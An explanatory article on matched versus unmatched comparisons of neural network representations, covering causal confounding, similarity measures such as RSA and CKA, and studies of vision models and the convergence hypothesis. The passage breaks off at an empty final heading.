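# Matched and unmatched comparisons of neural networks: what each can show about learned representations

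## Representations, learning objectives and the logic of a matched comparison

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer below. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. Training a network means changing its weights, a little at a time over many examples, to improve a chosen quantity called the learning objective.

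A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in a given layer. For example, a photograph of a dog might produce 2,048 numbers in a late layer of a vision network, and the ordered list of those numbers is the photograph's representation in that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) collects these patterns in a matrix R. The matrix has a row for each of the N inputs and a column for each of the layer's p units, and each entry is one unit's activity in response to one input.

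Neuroscientists use the word "representation" in much the same way. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) treats a brain region's representation of a picture as the list of response strengths across the region's recording channels. These channels may be single neurons or voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures). A network and a brain region that respond to the same pictures therefore have matrices with the same number of rows but rarely the same number of columns.

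Researchers look at representations because outputs alone don't show whether two networks have learned the same ones. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must generally differ at some layer. But two networks can also give the same answers from quite different internal patterns, so equal accuracy is no evidence that two objectives produced the same representation.

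### Five learning objectives

Five objectives recur in research on this question. In each of them the network gives probabilities to a set of candidate answers, and training raises the probability of the right one. For a single example, training lowers the number

loss = −log p(right answer).

The objectives differ in what they set as the question and where they get the answer.

In supervised classification, a network is trained to predict category labels that people assigned. The standard dataset, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the network assigns each photograph a probability for every category. The loss has no term that rewards distinguishing photographs with the same label.

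Self-supervised contrastive learning needs no labels. A program makes two altered copies of every image, typically by cropping at random and shifting the colours, and the network turns each copy into a vector. For a copy with vector z, the right answer is the other copy of the same image, with vector z⁺. The wrong answers are copies of other images in the batch, the group of examples that the computer processes together. In a common version,

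p(right copy) = exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ),

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the right copy and all the wrong ones. The alterations matter a good deal. If they change the colours, the loss falls when the vectors carry less information about colour.

Image-text training uses the same formula but replaces the second copy of the image with a caption. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and the correct match for each image is its own caption among all the captions in the batch. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. Because the web has hundreds of millions of captioned images, image-text models are usually trained on very large datasets. This link between the type of training and the size of the dataset causes much of the difficulty described below.

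The remaining two objectives are used for language. In masked-word prediction, which Google used to train BERT, a program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides. In next-word prediction, which is used to train the GPT models, the network predicts each word from only the words before it. The loss for a text w₁, …, w_T is the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over its positions. In practice the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words. Both objectives are self-supervised, because the correct answers come from the text itself.

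These labels can each cover several different training methods. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) sorts vision models into supervised, self-supervised and image-text families, and its self-supervised family includes both networks that reconstruct missing parts of a picture and networks that match two views of it. A finding about "self-supervision" may therefore reflect only one of these methods, or an average over several.

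### The matched contrast

The objective is one of several things that shape a trained network. The representation can be written as a function of all of them:

R = F(D, A, O, H, s).

D is the training data, A is the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers), and O is the objective. H is the training recipe, which covers the remaining choices, such as learning rate, number of steps and batch size. The seed s is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

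Now let m(R) be any score computed from the representation, for instance how well it predicts brain responses. The matched contrast between objectives O₁ and O₀ is

Δ(D, A, H) = average over s of [ m(F(D, A, O₁, H, s)) − m(F(D, A, O₀, H, s)) ].

To estimate Δ, a researcher trains several networks with each objective, changes only the seed within each group, and subtracts one group's average score from the other's. Averaging is necessary because even two runs that differ only in the seed end with somewhat different representations. Δ has a separate value for each combination of data, architecture and recipe (the letters in brackets on the left), and these values may differ.

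Two studies from November 2026 show how much "everything else fixed" can cover, though neither varies the objective. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures. Within each model size, its networks share the training tokens, data order, seed, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), depth, width and evaluation code, and three of the architectures train on identical batches. The comparison stops before any fine-tuning because differences in later training could be mistaken for differences in architecture. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) varies the data. It trains small GPT-2 networks on five text collections, with five seeds per collection, for a total of 25 networks that share one tokenizer and one training recipe. Three of the collections contain the same computer functions, written as C source code, assembly language and binary, so across those three the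 content of D is also fixed and only its form changes.

Objectives are harder to isolate because each has its own requirements. Image-text training needs captions and classification needs labels, so "the same data" can only mean the same images, with the captions or labels counted as part of O. Contrastive learning also needs altered copies of each image, which classification does not require. A network trained to predict the next word must not have access to later words, but one trained to predict masked words needs them, so information flows differently through otherwise identical architectures. Even a shared learning rate may suit one objective better than the other. A matched contrast therefore measures the combined effect of an objective and its requirements, which is well defined as long as the researcher specifies those requirements.

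Epidemiologists call this condition consistency. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that the exposure under study must be defined well enough that each individual has a single outcome for each level of it. When an exposure comes in several versions with different effects, the estimate is an average over the versions.

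### Training as an intervention

The rest of the vocabulary comes from medicine. A patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the drug's average effect is the mean difference between them across a population. No one can observe both outcomes for the same patient at the same time, so trials assign the drug at random, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. Researchers who train networks can get a closer match by building the same architecture twice, starting both copies from the same weights, showing them the same images, and letting only one learn from captions.

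Causal theory distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* uses P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y after someone has set X to x, and P(Y | X = x) for its distribution among the cases where X turned out to be x. The two differ when X and Y share a cause, called a confounder.

Training sets O. The experimenter decides which network gets which objective, and neither the data nor the architecture has any influence on that decision. Downloading public models only observes O. The laboratory behind each model chose the objective along with the data, the size and the recipe, often for connected reasons: a company that can afford to gather 400 million captioned pictures can usually afford a bigger network too. A researcher who then picks twenty such models has chosen which cases to look at, and has changed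 nothing about how they came to be. The unmatched gap between two groups of public models is

average of m among models with O₁ − average of m among models with O₀,

and each average runs over whatever data, architectures and recipes happen to accompany that objective.

Statistical adjustment can repair some of this. Igelström and colleagues list the usual methods, which are restricting the sample to one level of the confounder, analysing each level separately, matching cases, or adding the confounder to a regression. All of them require data on every confounder that matters. They also require positivity, which means that each exposure must be possible at each combination of the other variables. Public vision models seriously violate positivity. Among the 64 that Ciernik and colleagues collected, only image-text models had trained on the largest class of datasets, and every model trained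 on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k, was supervised. Regression on such a collection cannot estimate what a supervised network would have learned from the largest datasets without assuming the answer. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) stresses that all causal inferences rest on assumptions, and inferences from public models depend especially heavily on them.

The simplest repair is to restrict which models are compared. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet-1k. This rules out the training images as an explanation for differences between supervised and self-supervised networks, but does not by itself equalise their training recipes.

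Other researchers pair existing models. *SEMASIA* (2026) selects "control" and "treatment" models from a public library so that each pair is meant to differ in only one factor, and attributes any systematic difference to that factor. This inference is sound if the models' makers changed nothing else. In one set of pairs, however, the control models were trained directly on ImageNet-1k, while the treatment models were trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k, so they had an extra phase of training as well as extra images.

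*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) likewise finds matched subsets inside a large mixed collection, among them seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different web datasets. It scores each model by how widely its object representations recur in other models. Scores hardly differed between six networks trained on ImageNet-1k and six trained on ImageNet-21k, matched by architecture family. But in a separate set of four networks that differed only in training data, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056 and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Matching D therefore requires matching what the images depict as well as how many there are.

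These cases also show that a comparison can be matched regardless of who trained the models. A family of public models counts as matched if its makers deliberately varied one factor and kept the rest the same.

Adjusted comparisons can mislead in two more ways. First, a researcher may adjust for a consequence of the objective. If captions improve a network's accuracy and better accuracy improves its match to the brain, then comparing only networks of equal accuracy removes part of the effect under study. Second, laboratories tend to release models that work well, and a model can work well because of its objective or its data. Because of this selection, a weak objective may go together with unusually good data among released models, even if the two were unrelated among all models ever trained.

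Researchers sometimes attribute a difference in performance to the wrong cause. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined a claim about puzzles that require judging whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that purely feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, failed at these puzzles, while a version with attention succeeded. They concluded that feedback mechanisms such as attention were probably important for abstract visual reasoning. Funke and colleagues took a standard feed-forward network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on 28,000 examples per puzzle, and reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles. The systems that succeeded had differed from those that failed in many ways besides feedback.

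### An invented example

Suppose a network's score for matching brain responses depends on only two factors, with no noise. The score starts at 0.30, rises by 0.08 if the network was trained on a large dataset, and rises by 0.02 if it was trained with captions.

Seven public models exist. Three learned from captions in large datasets, and each scores 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.40. Four learned from images alone. One of those had a large dataset and scores 0.38, and the other three had small datasets and each score 0.30, so the four average (0.38 + 3 × 0.30)/4 = 0.32.

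The gap between the groups is 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08, four times the true effect of captions. If all the image-only models had trained on large datasets, they would have averaged 0.38 instead of 0.32, so dataset size accounts for 0.06 of the gap and captions for only 0.02. A matched pair gives the correct effect of 0.02, whether both models trained on large datasets (0.40 − 0.38) or both on small ones (0.32 − 0.30).

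An analyst who suspects that dataset size affects the scores could also recover the 0.02 from the public models by comparing only those with large datasets. The estimate would then depend on the one image-only model in that group. If an unlucky seed had lowered that model's score to 0.36, the apparent effect of captions would double to 0.04. Network size could also distort the estimate. If the three caption models were bigger networks, and size added 0.01 to each of their scores, the comparison would give 0.03 instead of 0.02, and an analyst who had not recorded network size would have no way to notice.

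### When the effect depends on the data

Now change the rule so that captions help only on large data. The two versions predict these scores:

| | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images only, either rule | 0.30 (three public models) | 0.38 (one public model) |
| Captions, always helpful | 0.32 (no public model) | 0.40 (three public models) |
| Captions, helpful only on large data | 0.30 (no public model) | 0.40 (three public models) |

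A researcher with a modest budget might train a matched pair of networks, with and without captions, on the small dataset. Both would score 0.30, so the contrast would be zero. More seeds would not change this, because captions have no effect on small data. But it would be wrong to conclude that captions do not affect the match to the brain in general, because they add 0.02 on large data.

This is an interaction, a case where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* gives the formal condition. Write Y(c, l) for the score with captions (c = 1) or without (c = 0), and with large data (l = 1) or small (l = 0). The effect of captions at data size l is then

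g(l) = average of Y(1, l) − average of Y(0, l),

and an interaction is present if g(1) differs from g(0). Under the second rule g(1) is 0.02 and g(0) is 0.

The two rules give each of the seven public models the same score, so those models cannot show which rule is right. The rules differ only for caption models trained on small datasets, and no such model exists. An additive regression on the seven scores gives 0.02 for captions, which a researcher may report as the effect at any dataset size. The matched pair on small data would show that this is a mistake, but it could not have shown the benefit on large data. Seeing the whole pattern requires matched pairs at both sizes, which means four kinds of network.

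Matched experiments tend to be small because training four kinds of network takes more compute than training two, and large networks take the most. This is a practical concern. *Physics of Language Models* reports that at the scale common in academic research, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, differences between architectures can nearly disappear once researchers tune the models carefully.

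Igelström and colleagues point out that whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale of measurement. Under the first rule, captions add 0.02 at both dataset sizes, so there is no interaction on an additive scale. But the relative gain is 6.7 per cent on small data and 5.3 per cent on large, so there is an interaction on a ratio scale. Two laboratories could disagree about an interaction in identical networks if one reported correlations and the other squared correlations.

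### Linear predictivity, RSA and linear CKA

So far m has stood for any score. Most work in this field uses one of three scores, which differ in which changes to a representation affect them. Let R be the network's N × p matrix, as before, and let Z be an N × q matrix of responses to the same N inputs from a brain or another network, both with each column's mean subtracted. We write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

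**Linear predictivity** is the share of the variance in Z that weighted sums of the network's units can reproduce:

LP(R → Z) = 1 − min over W of ‖Z − RW‖² / ‖Z‖².

W is a p × q matrix of weights, fitted to the data. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this version. With 2,048 units and 1,000 images, there are more weights for each brain response than there are images to fit, so almost any network will reach a perfect score on the images used to fit W. Researchers therefore fit W on one set of inputs and compute the score on another. They usually also add a penalty on large weights, λ‖W‖², a method called ridge regression.

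*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* applies the procedure to recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. It fits regressions on 80 per cent of the data and uses them to predict the other 20 per cent, over ten random splits. Neural responses to the same picture vary between showings, and no model could predict that variation, so the analysis divides the explained variance by the variance that repeats across showings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applies ridge regression to brain scans and first picks the layer that does best on the training images for each network and brain region. Such a choice is part of m, and a matched comparison must make it by the same rule for both objectives.

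If the network's units are mixed or stretched by an invertible matrix T, R becomes RT. The weights T⁻¹W then give exactly the predictions that W gave before, so the score does not change. Linear predictivity is therefore invariant to every invertible linear transformation of the predictor R, but not to such transformations of Z. It is also asymmetric. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) notes that predicting R from Z may give a very different score. The ridge penalty reduces the invariance somewhat. Rotating the units does not change the overall size of the weights, but shrinking one unit means its weights must grow to give the same predictions, which increases the penalty.

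**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** fits no weights at all. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it because nobody knows which unit in a model should correspond to which neuron or voxel. Their solution was to compare tables of dissimilarities. For inputs i and j, with rows rᵢ and rⱼ of R, the usual dissimilarity is

dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(rᵢ, rⱼ),

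where corr is the Pearson correlation across units. Doing the same for Z gives a second table, and the score is the correlation between them over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs:

RSA(R, Z) = corr(d^R, d^Z).

With 92 pictures, there are 4,186 pairs. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for this last step, since a model may predict the order of the dissimilarities correctly but not their exact sizes. *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses Pearson's correlation, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses Spearman's, which is a rank correlation.

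Wu and colleagues write that rotation does not affect RSA, but Klabunde and colleagues, in their table of measures, list RSA as affected under its default settings. The answer depends on which dissimilarity measure RSA uses. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances and angles, so RSA built on those does not change. The Pearson correlation, however, first subtracts each pattern's own mean across units, and a rotation can change that mean. For example, the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, and their correlation is −0.5, so their dissimilarity is 1.5. A rotation can turn them into (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. These are still at right angles, but both now have a mean of zero, so their correlation is 0 and their dissimilarity is 1. Correlation-based RSA is unaffected by the overall level and strength of each pattern, so doubling a network's response to one picture, or adding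 the same constant to every unit's response to it, does not change the result.

**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares tables of pairwise similarity, with dot products as the entries. Kornblith and colleagues show that it reduces to a short formula:

CKA(R, Z) = ‖RᵀZ‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖ZᵀZ‖).

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of the network and every unit of the target, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score doesn't change if the network and target are swapped, if the activity is rotated or reflected, or if all activity is multiplied by one constant.

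Stretching a representation along one direction can change linear CKA without changing linear predictivity. For example, one network might have two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a second network the same two units, but with one responding ten times as strongly. Each network's responses can be linearly predicted perfectly from the other's, so linear predictivity is 1 in both directions, but linear CKA is 101/(√2 × √10,001), or about 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should be sensitive to this difference because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar directions of large variance, and training by gradient descent is itself sensitive to stretching.

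The next table gives the effect of six changes to R, with linear predictivity in its plain least-squares form and RSA with correlation distances.

| Change to the network's activity | Linear predictivity, R → Z | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | same score | same score | same score |
| Multiplying everything by one positive constant | same score | same score | same score |
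| Rotating the whole pattern space | same score | can change | same score |
| Adding a fixed offset to each unit | same score | same score only after centring the columns | same score |
| Stretching some directions more than others | same score | can change | can change |
| Rescaling the response to one input | can change | same score | can change |

A matched contrast has the same blind spots. If captions only enlarged some directions of a network's activity relative to others, a least-squares predictivity score would give Δ = 0 with any number of seeds, while CKA or RSA could give a nonzero value. Wu and colleagues found this kind of difference between measures among their 35 ImageNet-1k models. They computed d′, the gap between average similarity within a family of models and average similarity across families, divided by the spread of the scores. The d′ was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for linear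 CKA, while linear predictivity separated the families less well. The geometric measures also separated supervised from self-supervised networks of the same architecture type, most clearly among convolutional networks.

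## Comparing 64 unrelated vision models: what the correlations show

Anyone can download hundreds of trained vision networks, and comparing them takes far less computation than training new ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, which Ciernik and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is a careful unmatched comparison of 64 vision models. They examined whether objective, training data, architecture or size best explains the pattern of similarities among the models.

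### From similarity to consistency

The collection has 14 image-text, 20 self-supervised and 30 supervised models. Of these, 24 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and 40 are transformers, which use attention to combine information from the whole image. The models range in size from about 12 million to about 1.4 billion parameters.

The researchers passed images from 23 datasets through every model. The datasets range from everyday photographs to satellite pictures and microscope images of tissue. For each dataset they computed linear CKA between every two models, using at most 10,000 images. Sixty-four models make 2,016 pairs, so each dataset A yields a list s_A of 2,016 similarities. The researchers then correlated these lists between datasets:

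consistency(A, B) = corr(s_A, s_B).

Over all 253 pairs of datasets, the mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The correlation is high when the models that are most similar to each other on one dataset, such as flowers, are also most similar on another, such as satellite pictures, even if no two models are very similar on either. A correlation of 0.756 means that the similarities on one dataset account for about 57 per cent of the variance in the similarities on another. Some datasets, notably a set of aircraft photographs and two medical collections, correlated only weakly with nearly all the others.

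Ciernik and colleagues repeated the calculation on chosen groups of model pairs to compare attributes such as training objective, size and architecture. Pairs of self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, and pairs of one image-text and one supervised model had the least consistent. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, but their similarities were not the most consistent. Model size affected consistency less than the objective did. Convolutional networks and transformers hardly differed, though pairs with one of each were slightly less consistent. The objective still had the largest effect under RSA and under a version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours, but some of the order changed. For instance, supervised pairs were more consistent than image-text pairs under the neighbour-weighted CKA.

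A group's consistency also depends on how varied the group is. Suppose a pair's similarity on any dataset is the sum of a stable part, with variance v across pairs, and a part peculiar to that dataset, with variance e. The expected correlation between two datasets is then

v / (v + e).

If the stable part of the similarities has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the dataset-specific part 0.10, the correlation is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. Halving the spread of the stable part lowers the correlation to 0.50, although the similarities shift between datasets as much as before. The self-supervised group mixes several training methods, including jigsaw puzzles and rotation detection, so its models are likely to vary. The paper suggests this variety as a possible reason for the result. It is probably not the whole reason, because the raw similarities also moved more from dataset to dataset in a cluster made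 up mainly of supervised models.

### Missing combinations

The authors warn that objective and training data overlap heavily in their collection. Counting the models in their appendix shows how heavily:

| Training images | Image-text | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| ImageNet-21k, alone or with ImageNet-1k | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Large (142 to 700 million images) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
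| Extra large (billions of images) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the twelve cells are empty. The nine ImageNet-21k models are also all transformers.

The image-text and supervised columns have no dataset class in common. Suppose an analyst uses only the models in these two columns and fits some score with a regression that adds an effect of objective to an effect of dataset. If the image-text models score 0.10 higher on average, the regression fits equally well whether it assigns all 0.10 to captions, all of it to the larger datasets, or 0.03 to captions and 0.07 to datasets, because every split predicts the same score for every model. The indicator variable for image-text models is exactly the sum of the indicators for large and extra-large datasets, so the least-squares equations have infinitely many solutions. Software will still give an answer, usually after dropping one of these variables. A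 ridge penalty will also give one, but the penalty then determines the split. Adding more models of the same kinds would not separate the two effects.

The self-supervised models form a bridge between the two columns, since they appear with both ImageNet-1k and the large datasets. An additive regression on all 64 models can therefore estimate the gap between image-text and supervised training in two steps:

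(image-text − self-supervised, on large data) + (self-supervised − supervised, on ImageNet-1k).

But the large-data step rests on four self-supervised models, all versions of Meta's DINOv2. The calculation also treats DINOv2's objective as equivalent to solving jigsaw puzzles on ImageNet-1k, and it assumes that objective and dataset size do not interact. That last assumption can't be checked here, because the additive model has six free parameters for six filled cells and so reproduces their averages exactly whether or not the two interact.

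The same gaps affect the consistency results. The least consistent group pairs image-text models with supervised models, and none of its 14 × 30 = 420 pairs has two models trained on the same class of dataset. In the most consistent group, which pairs self-supervised models with each other, 126 of the 190 pairs do. Ciernik and colleagues note that low consistency between ImageNet-21k models and large-data models may come from the objective rather than the dataset. The same caution applies to their comparison of objectives, where differences in consistency may come from the datasets.

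### Fixing architecture and size

In an appendix, the researchers made a tighter comparison using six anchor models. Three are ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, and three are large vision transformers, with one image-text, one self-supervised and one supervised model in each trio. The researchers paired each anchor with all the models trained with a given objective and measured how consistent the similarities between the paired models were across datasets. For every anchor, including the supervised and image-text ones, the similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent.

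This makes it unlikely that the main result came from an odd mix of architectures on one side of each pair. But only the anchor's architecture and size are fixed. Each anchor is still compared with the full self-supervised, supervised or image-text set, and the self-supervised set includes nine ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k. Training data also varies between most of the anchors. The supervised ResNet-50 and its self-supervised counterpart, SimCLR, were trained on the same images, but a matched test of group consistency would need many supervised ResNet-50s to compare with the nine self-supervised ones, and the collection has only one.

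Another appendix holds nearly everything fixed except the training data. It uses two versions of each of four convolutional architectures, one trained to classify ImageNet-1k images and the other to classify scenes from the Places365 collection. Similarities were more consistent among the scene-trained networks. Each group of four networks has only six pairs, so each correlation within a group is based on six numbers. Still, the result qualifies the finding that training data matters little, a finding the authors limit to large and varied datasets.

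### Related models are not separate observations

The 64 models also provide fewer than 64 independent pieces of evidence. The 14 image-text models learned from only six datasets, one of which merges two of the others. Many share a design and much of a training recipe. Any peculiarity in a laboratory's recipe will show up in all of its models and look like an effect of the training objective.

Linguists have the same problem when they compare languages. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) says that treating related languages as independent observations is statistically invalid, and uses family trees to correct for their relatedness. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, a hierarchical model in which each language's value is the sum of a part shared by its family and a part of its own. In the paper's example, which looks at the association between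 two grammatical features, this model fitted far better than one that treated the languages as independent. The hierarchical model showed a correlation across families, but it was unclear whether the features were also correlated within them.

A standard formula gives a sense of the cost. If n models come in families of m, and two members of a family have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average the models are worth about

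n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 64 models in families of four and ρ = 0.8, that is 64/3.4, or about 19. These family sizes and correlations are invented, but the direction is general. Counting pairs makes matters look better than they are, since each model appears in 63 of the 2,016 pairs. A safer analysis resamples whole models or whole families. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Mahner and colleagues, includes such a check: when the authors left out entire model families, the ranking of the remaining models by their score still correlated at 0.83 with the original.

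### Other collections give other rankings

Different collections of models sometimes give different rankings of the factors, as expected if the ranking depends on which models happen to exist. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) reports that architecture family is the main predictor of similarity. Transformers formed one tight cluster even though their objectives were quite different (supervised, self-supervised and image-text), and convolutional networks formed a looser one. Part of the disagreement arises because this study measured similarity itself, while Ciernik and colleagues measured its consistency. But Ciernik and colleagues also mapped raw similarities on three datasets, and saw clusters by objective and no obvious clusters by architecture.

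Medical imaging provides another case. Pathology encoders are networks that turn microscope images of tissue into vectors for use in diagnosis and research. Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, compare 12 encoders for small image patches and six for whole slides, using slides from two large cancer collections. To weigh objective against architecture they define

Δ_obj = average similarity of pairs with the same objective − average similarity of pairs with different objectives,

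and Δ_arch in the same way for architecture. Since each is a plain difference between averages, either can pick up the other's effect. Suppose sharing an architecture adds 0.10 to a pair's similarity and sharing an objective adds nothing. If 80 per cent of same-objective pairs share an architecture, against 30 per cent of different-objective pairs, then Δ_obj comes out at 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.05.

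Comparing objectives only among pairs that share an architecture would remove this error, but the collection allows this for only some objectives. It includes transformers trained on tissue images alone and transformers trained with text, so those two objectives can be compared while the broad architecture stays the same. The only supervised patch encoder, ResNet50, is also the only plain convolutional network, so comparing these 12 models can't show whether labels or convolution make it different.

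The answer may also depend on the magnification and the measure. Among the patch encoders that take images of the same size, average linear CKA on one of the cancer collections fell from 0.555 at 5× magnification to 0.498 at 20×, where finer detail of the cells is visible. Among the slide encoders, linear CKA's ranking of the pairs had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from another form of CKA, but only 0.129 with the ranking from a measure based on canonical correlations. Chanda and Madiraju also cite an earlier comparison of six pathology models, by Mishra and colleagues, which found no consistent evidence that a shared type of training makes representations more alike.

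### The convergence hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim from unmatched comparisons, that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a single shared one, whatever the networks' objective, data or architecture. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and sentences as shadows of one underlying world. On this view, good models of either should recover the same structure.

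Their main score is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, list its k closest inputs according to one model and its k closest according to another, and take the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = average over inputs of |N₁ ∩ N₂| / k.

Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a set of 19 transfer tasks had higher neighbour overlap with each other. To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. With k = 10, this score means the two lists share between one and two neighbours out of ten. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the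 choice of score matters, because the trend with capability in the original work was clear for neighbour overlap but very weak for CKA.

The authors suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. A contrastive learner that separates things that occur together from things that don't will, at its optimum, give two observations a dot product equal to

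log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant.

This is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is high when they occur together more often than chance. If images and sentences each correspond one-to-one with events in the world, these probabilities are the same for both, so both learners end up with the same table of dot products. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a similar theorem: if two kinds of data depict one world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world, the solutions agree up to a rotation.

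The one-to-one condition is the argument's weak point when applied to real data. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a photograph cannot depict an abstract idea such as a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the less informative kind of data to limit how similar the representations can become.

### What very different models can show

Unmatched comparisons are well suited to showing that a feature of a model or its training is unnecessary for some property. If the property appears in models trained with and without captions, with and without attention, and on small and large datasets, then none of those features is necessary for it. Missing combinations of features matter much less here, because one model that has the property and was trained without captions is enough to show that captions are unnecessary.

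In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for such properties in more than 200,000 dimensions, each a weighted combination of a layer's units. They call a dimension universal if other networks' activity can predict it well. They used one set of 20 networks that differed only in starting weights, another of 19 architectures trained on the same classification task, and a third of nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. Most dimensions were specific to one network, but in each set a small number recurred in nearly all the networks, and brain activity predicted these best. Dimensions that matched the brain but appeared in only a few networks were rare.

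Mahner and colleagues reached a similar result with 162 models and 22,248 photographs of objects. They reduced each model's table of similarities to 50 dimensions, matched the dimensions one-to-one between models, and scored how closely each one recurred in other models, with 0 meaning chance. The highest score was 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single model. People could find no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped pictures by kind of object.

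The paper also concludes that no single factor, including the objective, accounts for universality, but its controlled comparisons support this less firmly for the objective than for the architecture. Among 64 ImageNet-1k classifiers, architecture type explained an estimated 7 per cent of the variance in universality, which was not significant. Among networks with the same architecture and images but different visual tasks, the type of task explained 60 per cent. In a family of nine models trained with captions, without them or with both objectives combined, the objective explained an estimated 38 per cent. This was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but nine models are too few to show that the objective has no effect. So universal dimensions appear under many objectives, as the elimination argument requires, but the objective may still change how many of them a network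 has.

### Shared training data as a rival explanation

Comparing unrelated models can rule out a feature as the cause of their agreement only if that feature varies among the models. Nearly all public vision models learned from photographs that people chose to put on the internet, so their agreement could reflect those photographs rather than the world at large. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data. It uses "independently trained" to describe models with different designs and data selection methods, but not necessarily different data sources.

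Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, with experiments on how much two models' datasets and tasks overlap. More overlap in either went with more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. Shared data therefore contributes to the similarity, but so do shared tasks.

Other evidence limits how much the exact choice of images can explain. Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP models trained on different web collections and found that their universality scores varied less than those of seven models drawn at random. However, all seven collections are broad samples of the web, so they may be nearly interchangeable for this purpose. The network trained only on faces had the lowest score in its own set, which suggests that a larger change in content can lower universality.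 A stronger test would use equally varied datasets with different regularities, for example by altering which objects appear together.

Shared architecture is another possible explanation for similarity between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models less alike, lowering their average CKA from 0.864 to 0.612. High similarity between trained transformers may therefore come partly from their common design. Chen and Bonner also found shared dimensions in untrained vision networks. These dimensions must come from the images and the architecture, but they matched the brain much less well than the dimensions shared by trained networks.

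Rival explanations are hard to separate when a collection has only a few models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three language models that read text in one direction had higher CKA with each other than with a fourth that reads in both directions. The paper notes that architecture and objective vary together with the kind of training data, and it does not settle what explains the difference.

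### Recalibrating the trend

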